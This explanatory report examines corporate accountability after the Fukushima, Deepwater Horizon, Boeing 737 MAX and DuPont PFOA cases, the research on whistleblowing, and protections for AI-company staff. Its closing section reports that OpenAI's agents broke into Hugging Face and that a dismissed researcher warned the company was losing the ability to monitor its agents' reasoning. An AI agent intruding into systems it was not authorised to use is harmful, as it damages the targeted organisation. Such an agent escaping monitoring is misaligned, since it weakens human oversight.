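Japanese judges disagreed about whether Tepco's executives should have acted on the warning. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them, and three former executives stood trial. A court acquitted them in 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable. *News Watch*, published by the Tokyo anti-nuclear group CNIC, criticises the judges for not asking why the defendants had delayed measures that employees had requested and the executive committee had approved. The Supreme Court made the two surviving defendants' acquittals final in March 2025.

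Shareholders fared better at first. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) in a lawsuit brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022). The shareholders sued on Tepco's behalf, so the money would have gone to the company. According to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022), the presiding judge said the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility". He found that Tepco could have prevented the disaster by making the most important rooms watertight. The work would have taken about two years, less time than the executives had, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022).

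The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen so large a wave (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court (TerraDaily).

The disagreement is about how reliable a warning must be before directors have to spend money on it. If they may wait for solid scientific agreement, the High Court was right, because experts did dispute the 2002 assessment. But a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Watertight doors cost very little compared with three meltdowns, and Tepco could have fitted them while the experts were still arguing. The 2022 judgment seems closer to how a careful engineer would decide. Hindsight may still have influenced it, and one of the shareholders' lawyers thought the judges' visit to the ruined plant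 might explain their strong language.

The Japanese state has escaped liability. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected claims by thousands of residents, on the grounds that the real tsunami was so much bigger than the predicted one that the defences the government might have ordered would probably have failed. Lower courts still follow this ruling. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered Tepco to pay 103 plaintiffs about 90 million yen between them but did not hold the government responsible, as Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court had dismissed appeals in nine similar lawsuits that January, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Under the 2022 ruling, a regulator that would have demanded only weak precautions can argue that its failure to demand any made no difference.

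Taxpayers have nevertheless carried much of the cost. The state lent Tepco money for compensation to keep the company from collapsing. In November 2026 the national Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover the money in the 2050 financial year at the earliest, or 15 years later if Tepco's share price did not rise, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that courts are still awarding damages and that more than 22,600 people had not returned home by May 2026.

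Japan's main reform was to move nuclear safety regulation out of the economy ministry. In 2012 it created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, which can apply new safety standards to old reactors and refuse to let them restart. Two reactors at the Shika plant, for example, have been idle since 2011, and the Authority is still reviewing one of them.

Courts now rely heavily on the Authority's judgement. In March 2026 shareholders failed to stop the owner of Shika from planning a restart. The judge said that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting a reactor after experts had examined its safety, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. Relying on experts in this way is sensible only if they have genuine data. In September 2026 two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering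 with earthquake data (Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026)).

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

BP had hired the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well.

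Hours before the explosion, the crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well. If the cement was holding, the pressure should have stayed low, but it kept rising. Members of the crew explained this away as a harmless effect of the heavy drilling mud, tried the test on a different pipe, got the result they wanted and carried on. Transocean's rules allowed anyone on the rig to stop the work, but such authority is of little use to people who don't recognise the danger. Nobody used it, because those who looked at the readings had accepted the explanation.

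President Obama's national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in January 2011. It traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. For example, Halliburton's own laboratory tests had suggested that the cement mixture was unstable, and BP changed its plan for closing the well several times in the last week without properly assessing the risks. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and several of BP's choices saved time, but the commission could not prove that anyone had deliberately traded safety for money. The Senate had blocked a bill to let the commission compel witnesses, so it relied partly on a separate investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, which had that power.

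That regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had since 1982 leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated their safety. The revenue came to billions of dollars a year, and successive governments wanted more of it. The agency's safety work was short of money and expertise, and it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf. BP paid about $1 million a day to run the Deepwater Horizon, and the maximum fine of $35,000 a day for each violation was less than the cost of an hour's delay.

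The agency approved BP's plan for closing the well the same day BP applied. It had no rule requiring the pressure test or explaining how to read the result, so it had little basis for objecting. Since the early 1990s, it had also considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but it left them voluntary after the industry resisted.

Within weeks of the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later the department divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections. New rules made safety management systems compulsory and required independent experts to check the design of wells and the equipment that closes them in an emergency.

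BP paid far more than Union Carbide had. An American law capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules, but BP gave up that protection early on under intense political pressure. In 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and assigned 67% of the blame to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. The following year BP agreed to pay the federal government and five states $20.8 billion over up to 18 years. TerraDaily calls this the highest fine ever imposed on a company in the United States, although only $5.5 billion was a civil penalty and much of the rest was compensation. By 2018 BP estimated the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion.

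The contractors paid much less than BP. Transocean agreed to $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and Halliburton settled most private claims for about $1.1 billion. BP's contracts also indemnified the contractors against most of their liability for the pollution. Such clauses are common in the oil industry because they establish in advance who must insure the risk, but they also give a contractor less to lose if its work, such as cementing a well, fails.

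In criminal court, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and to obstructing Congress, and paid $4 billion. Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying evidence, for which the maximum fine was $200,000. Prosecutors also charged five individuals, with these results:

- Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP's supervisors on the rig, faced manslaughter charges. Judges threw out some of them and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. A jury acquitted Kaluza of a minor pollution offence, and Vidrine pleaded guilty to the same offence and got ten months' probation.
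- David Rainey, a BP vice-president, stood trial over what he had told investigators about the size of the leak. A jury acquitted him.
- Kurt Mix, a BP engineer, had deleted text messages. A judge overturned his conviction for obstruction, and he later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and got six months' probation.
- Anthony Badalamenti, a Halliburton manager, pleaded guilty to destroying computer evidence about the cement and got a year's probation.

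None of the five had set BP's budgets or schedules. The supervisors were close enough to the pressure test for prosecutors to connect them with the deaths, but the managers with the most influence over how BP drilled its wells were the hardest to link to one fatal act. This illustrates Bovens's problem of many hands.

### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

Boeing began designing the 737 MAX in 2011, when airlines were ordering a more efficient aircraft from its rival Airbus. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason on 10 March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

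The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it. American law allows delegated certification, in which the regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff approve parts of the product. For the MAX it worked roughly as follows:

1. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the existing 737. Many unchanged parts could then keep meeting older standards.
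2. Boeing and the FAA agreed on a set of certification plans. Each listed the rules that a system had to meet and the tests or analysis that would show that it met them.
3. The FAA decided which plans to check itself and which to leave to Boeing. At first it delegated 28 of 87. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it had delegated 79 of 91.
4. Boeing's engineers carried out the tests and wrote the safety assessments, which included a judgement of how dangerous each possible failure would be.
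5. Other Boeing employees, acting as the FAA's authorised representatives, reviewed the delegated work and signed that it met the rules.
6. The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017, relying on those signatures wherever it had not checked the work itself.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and correct it within about four seconds. On that assumption a malfunction was not catastrophic, so the software could depend on a single sensor. Boeing later made the software much more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of these changes or did not understand them.

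A separate group at the FAA decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, persuaded the FAA group to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The group did not know how often the software could operate.

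The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the 737 MAX in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation in which it obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, mostly from Boeing. According to one document, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this test but did not tell the FAA, and the committee found no rule that clearly required them to. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure from the company.

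The committee also blamed the FAA, where about 45 staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues treat this as a sign that the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently.

The committee's most troubling evidence concerns the FAA's conduct between the two crashes. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. The FAA had the information and the power to ground the aircraft, but did so only after China, the European Union and others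 had acted.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the representatives a manufacturer chose, and to check assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating work on critical systems. The law also banned companies from interfering with the representatives. This has not entirely worked. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). That is a trivial amount for Boeing, which sells single aircraft for tens of millions of dollars.

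### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. It also signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant it would drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money, $1.77 billion, went to airlines that had lost business while the MAX was grounded. Another $500 million went to the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a fine.

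Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Prosecutors concluded that May that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After the change of government, the Justice Department proposed a deal that required no plea, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)).

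Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion under the new deal. That included $444.5 million for the families and a second $243.6 million fine. The remaining $455 million, two-fifths of the total, was for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes, which a careful manufacturer would have to pay for anyway. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He still dismissed the case in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse.

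An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families had argued that prosecutors negotiated the 2021 agreement without their knowledge, and O'Connor agreed in 2022 that this had violated their legal rights. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. Cassell is not neutral, and Boeing says that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 deal. Even so, a right that the courts recognise but will not enforce at any stage gives victims very little power over a prosecutor.

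The government's two compensation funds total $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families have also sued Boeing, and a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight. In Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, her mother, Nadia Milleron, objects that because Boeing admitted liability, the trial did not examine who in the company was responsible. Wood (2026) reported in *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* that Boeing was due to face a third federal jury in August 2026.

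Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing had made him a scapegoat. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

### Where the same arrangements did not end in disaster

Inquiries attribute these disasters to captured regulators, conflicting duties and delegated checks. All three also existed in places where nothing comparable happened, and comparing those cases with the disasters can show which details mattered.

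American regulators delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees long before the MAX. The Boeing 777, certified this way in the 1990s, has an excellent record. From February 2009 to January 2025, American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person, and delegation was routine throughout. This makes it hard to argue that delegation is bound to fail, but it does not prove that delegation is safe, because airline safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

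However, the system had changed between the two aircraft. For the 777, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers as representatives, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. From 2009, Boeing chose most of the representatives itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. The House committee thought this had weakened the FAA's control, and the 2020 law partly reversed the change. One aircraft under each system is too few to prove the effect, but the change is a plausible reason why the same general arrangement worked better in the 1990s.

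Japan provides a better comparison because every nuclear plant had the same captured regulator. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground. Japan Atomic Power had started to raise the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant after the prefecture published a tsunami forecast. The work was unfinished when the tsunami struck, and one pump flooded, but the others kept two of the three emergency generators running. The court that ruled against Tepco's executives in 2022 also noted that other companies had made some rooms watertight. Capture left each company free to decide how careful to be. Tepco was less careful than some other operators, and a stronger regulator would have made the most difference at the company least inclined to act on its own.

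Oil agencies were often responsible for both promotion and safety. Britain's energy department had both jobs until the government moved safety to its general workplace regulator after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people. Norway's petroleum directorate kept both until 2004. A floating platform capsized there in 1980, killing 123 people, but Norway had no other rig disaster on that scale for more than two decades afterwards. The US Minerals Management Service had overseen thousands of wells since 1982 without a blowout like Macondo. A conflict of interest is a good reason to split an agency, since it gives officials a motive to go easy on companies. But the record does not show that a split alone prevents disasters, and the American agency's lack of engineers and weak fines may have mattered as much as its conflict of interest.

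Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. That plant had dozens of small leaks in the five years before Bhopal, but none caused mass deaths. In August 1985, a leak of another chemical there sent about 135 people to hospital. The American plant had better equipment and faced stronger regulators, and far fewer people lived close to it, so it is difficult to say which difference protected nearby residents.

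These comparisons weaken the inquiries' broad explanations more than their detailed findings. What happened at other companies does not change the findings that Tepco had calculated a 15-metre wave by 2008 and that Boeing had a 2012 record of its test pilot taking ten seconds to react.

### The four disasters compared

| | Bhopal | Fukushima | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
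| Who made the decisive choices? | Managers of the Indian subsidiary, in a plant whose basic design came from the American parent | Tepco executives who put off new tsunami defences | BP's managers and well team, with serious mistakes by Transocean and Halliburton | Boeing's managers and engineers |
| Who could have stopped them? | The parent company and the state government | The nuclear safety agency | The Minerals Management Service, and anyone on the rig | The FAA |
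| What did the overseer know? | That the plant had already had a fatal leak | From 2006, that a tsunami could cut off all power | BP's plan for closing the well, but too little to judge it | Too little about MCAS at first; after the first crash, that more crashes were likely |
| Who paid? | Union Carbide, $470 million; Indian taxpayers for much of the relief and clean-up | Tepco, with money from the state | BP, about $65 billion; its contractors, much less | Boeing, including $944.5 million in two government funds for families |
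| What happened to individuals? | Seven Indian managers convicted, then bailed | Former executives acquitted; award against four directors overturned | Three people on probation, two acquitted | One pilot acquitted |
| Which rules changed? | Powers to close plants in India; disclosure of chemicals in the United States | A separate regulator that can keep reactors shut | Separate agencies for revenue, leasing and safety; compulsory safety management | More FAA control over manufacturers' representatives |

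## Company documents and insider reports: what organisations knew

Investigators were able to read Boeing's and BP's internal messages because people had died in highly visible disasters. When a chemical causes disease over decades, no obvious event prompts an inquiry, and the company that uses the chemical may be the only organisation that has studied it. DuPont, one of the largest American chemical companies, was in this position with perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Outsiders learned what DuPont knew only after a family of cattle farmers sued and a court ordered the company to hand over its files.

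### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA from 1951 to 2013 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, on the Ohio River. The plant poured it into the river, sent it up the chimneys and buried it in landfills, from which it leaked into wells. A law professor and an economist, Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used the court files to work out what the company's staff knew and when:

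- By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978 a company doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the decade, DuPont also knew that PFOA did not break down in the environment and built up in the body.
- In 1981 3M, which supplied the chemical, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had defects of the same kind. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but the company's own guidelines treated a rate of 20% as alarming. It moved women out of the unit and told neither the authorities nor the neighbours.
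- In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant, and tests found PFOA in it.
- In 1988 DuPont learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals.

In May 1984, after the water tests, the heads of DuPont's nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

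The Tennants farmed beside one of DuPont's landfills, and in the mid-1990s their cattle were dying after drinking from a nearby creek. Local regulators blamed the family's care of the animals. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies, found a passing mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of DuPont's internal documents. DuPont settled with the family in 2001, but Bilott had already found enough to bring a class action for about 70,000 people who had drunk contaminated water. He also sent the most important documents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

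The EPA accused DuPont of eight violations of laws that require companies to report chemical dangers. DuPont settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. This included a $10.25 million fine, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. In 1984, DuPont's managers had estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million in annual profit at risk, so the settlement equalled one or two months of that profit.

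The class action cost DuPont much more, because the company agreed to pay for an independent panel of scientists to study the exposed population. Bilott's team offered residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 residents had claims for these conditions. DuPont lost several early trials and settled all the claims for $670.7 million in February 2017.

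By then DuPont had moved the business into a separate company, Chemours. In 2025, 41 years after DuPont tested the tap water, a judge ordered Chemours to stop illegal discharges from Washington Works into the Ohio River. In June 2026 Chemours agreed to the first federal settlement with a manufacturer of PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. CBS News' *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS* reports that $22.5 million of the total is a penalty and most of the rest is for clean drinking water and pollution controls.

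North Carolina's attorney general called the federal deal inadequate (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million*, 2026). In September, Chemours, DuPont and another successor company, Corteva, agreed to pay the state and its local governments $455 million over 15 years (Chemical Processing, *Chemours, DuPont and Corteva Reach $455M PFAS Settlement with North Carolina*, 2026).

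### Whether polluting paid

In 1984, DuPont's executives turned down a cheap incinerator. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to a memo from the meeting, and Shapira and Zingales value the total at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They compare this with what DuPont paid over PFOA up to 2017, converting each payment into its 1984 value at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar grows to almost $22 in 33 years, so a dollar of damages due in 2017 would have seemed to cost less than five cents in 1984.

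| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | less than $0.1 million |
| Drinking-water class action | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| EPA settlement | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 claims | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | about $1.1 billion | about $100 million |

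With the incinerator, DuPont would certainly have spent $18.8 million. Without it, the company faced sanctions worth $100 million if it was caught. If p is the chance of being caught, polluting was cheaper whenever

p × $100 million < $18.8 million,

or when p was below about 19%.

Shapira and Zingales value the future profits from using PFOA at about $1.1 billion, so stopping altogether would have made no financial sense for DuPont even if it had been certain of being caught. For society as a whole, the incinerator was clearly worth far more than it cost. They put the harm to the health of the 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate.

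The 19% figure is based on the assumption that the executives foresaw the sanctions exactly, cared only about the average return to shareholders and expected no cost from a damaged reputation. It also depends on the incinerator removing the whole liability, which is doubtful because DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for more than thirty years. If the incinerator had avoided only half the sanctions, polluting would have paid at any chance of detection below about 38%.

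The $18.8 million is what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. If it had shut in 2013 along with PFOA production, it would have cost about $15 million, and the threshold would have fallen to about 15%. A loss of reputation worth another $100 million would have halved the threshold. Later settlements make little difference, because even a further $2 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth only about $43 million in 1984.

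Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the chance of being caught below 19%. In 1991 the EPA briefly offered lower penalties to companies that disclosed risks they had not reported, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. This is good evidence that companies rarely expected to be caught.

Their other argument is weaker. They list four lucky breaks behind the case against DuPont: a lawyer who knew the industry, candid emails that executives didn't realise a court could obtain, a new state rule that let healthy people claim the cost of medical monitoring, and the mass blood tests. If each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. But this is the chance of one route to discovery, and there may have been many others.

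No document shows the executives making this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. The executives may have persuaded themselves that PFOA was safe enough, much as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. But when DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study it further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Executives who sincerely thought the chemical harmless would have had less reason to put off the study. The files also come from lawsuits, and much of the chronology relies on Bilott's memoir, so DuPont's opponents had a large part in choosing what outsiders have read.

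### Why liability, regulation and reputation failed

Shavell's conditions for liability include that victims know what harmed them. DuPont's neighbours had never heard of PFOA, and the company tried to keep them from finding out. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down, and in 1994 executives who received a memo about PFOA had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Chemical companies also commonly offer claimants more money in return for secrecy, which leaves later victims without the evidence from earlier cases.

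Regulators relied on DuPont to report on itself. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, which was most likely to come from the manufacturer. DuPont, which had helped shape the law, reported PFOA under several different names. When it found PFOA levels above its own safety guideline of one part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement.

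Reputational damage failed as a control because the news came too late to hurt the people responsible. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched two news archives and found no coverage that blamed the business executives behind the decision. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability. The local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising and attacked the people who sued.

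All three controls needed information that only people inside the company had. Larger fines might have made this worse by giving the company more reason to hide the evidence. Shapira and Zingales instead favour paying insiders to come forward. They point out that Bilott learned about PFOA from a 3M press release announcing that the company would stop making the chemical, and that 3M did so only after one of its employees had gone to the regulator. Nobody at DuPont did the same. One employee later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

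### Who speaks up, and what happens to them

The best-known study of corporate whistleblowing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, 7%.

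Money seemed to have a large effect on whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keep at least 15% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in health care, because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because many staff handle a false medical bill, while an accounting fraud may involve only a few senior managers. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

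In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and his colleagues could name the employee who spoke up, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their job significantly changed as a result. Surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of compliance officers, suggest that retaliation is common for less dramatic reports too. In its 2020 survey, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017. Such a large rise in three years is hard to believe, and people who resent their employer may be more likely to see retaliation, but even the lower figure would deter many people from reporting.

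In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether fear of retaliation keeps people quiet. When American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly, workers filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace regulator. This evidence is especially useful because it concerns physical danger and does not depend on workers' accounts of their own motives.

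Companies usually prefer staff to complain internally. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from the internal hotlines of American public companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years. A busy hotline therefore seems to be a good sign, but it may not be the cause of these results, since managers who encourage staff to use a hotline may also be better at fixing problems.

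DuPont shows the limits of internal reporting. Its medical director warned the heads of the business units, who met to discuss his warning and overruled the doctors and lawyers. Shapira and Zingales argue that internal reports work when the problem is costing the company money, as theft does, and fail when fixing it would cost more than leaving it alone. In the second case, only a report to someone outside the company can help.

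It is uncertain how far the research on fraud applies to physical hazards. In both cases, employees who report take much the same personal risk, and insiders know things that an inspector could not easily discover. But fraud is a crime with a fairly clear definition, while a dangerous design may be legal, and experts may disagree about how dangerous it is. Rewards are also harder to arrange for safety warnings. Someone who exposes a fraud can receive a share of the money recovered, but preventing an explosion recovers no money, so the government would have to pay for the reward in another way.

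Legal protection is important for people who warn of hazards, and so is an overseer willing to back them. Allan McDonald, a senior Morton Thiokol engineer, opposed the Challenger launch and later told the presidential commission that he had. Thiokol then demoted him. It reversed the decision after members of Congress threatened its government contracts, and he went on to lead the redesign of the boosters.

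### Protection for staff at AI companies

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI said it would not enforce these agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mostly cover people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other methods had failed.

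California has since put part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

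The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices a danger may have to rely on more general laws. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, which excludes reports to journalists and independent safety organisations.

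US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees nationwide. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department was too slow, and win back their job with double back pay. Neither the California law nor the federal bill offers the kind of reward that seems to have helped expose fraud in health care.

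### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on AI safety and had recently posted about the dangers of AI. In September, for example, Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%.

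Their case is closely connected with an outside investigation. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, work in its offices for six days to study the break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

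Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext in a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

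In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a press leak, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of its recent pledge to embed outside evaluators.

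OpenAI says that it dismissed no one for raising safety concerns, and that an internal investigation found the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It says it agrees with the recommendations in their letter and still intends to bring in the evaluators. According to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC also understood that safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissals, but did not say who had told it this. OpenAI later said the researchers' statements had left out a further breach of trust. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company did not say whether it had told the researchers what this breach was.

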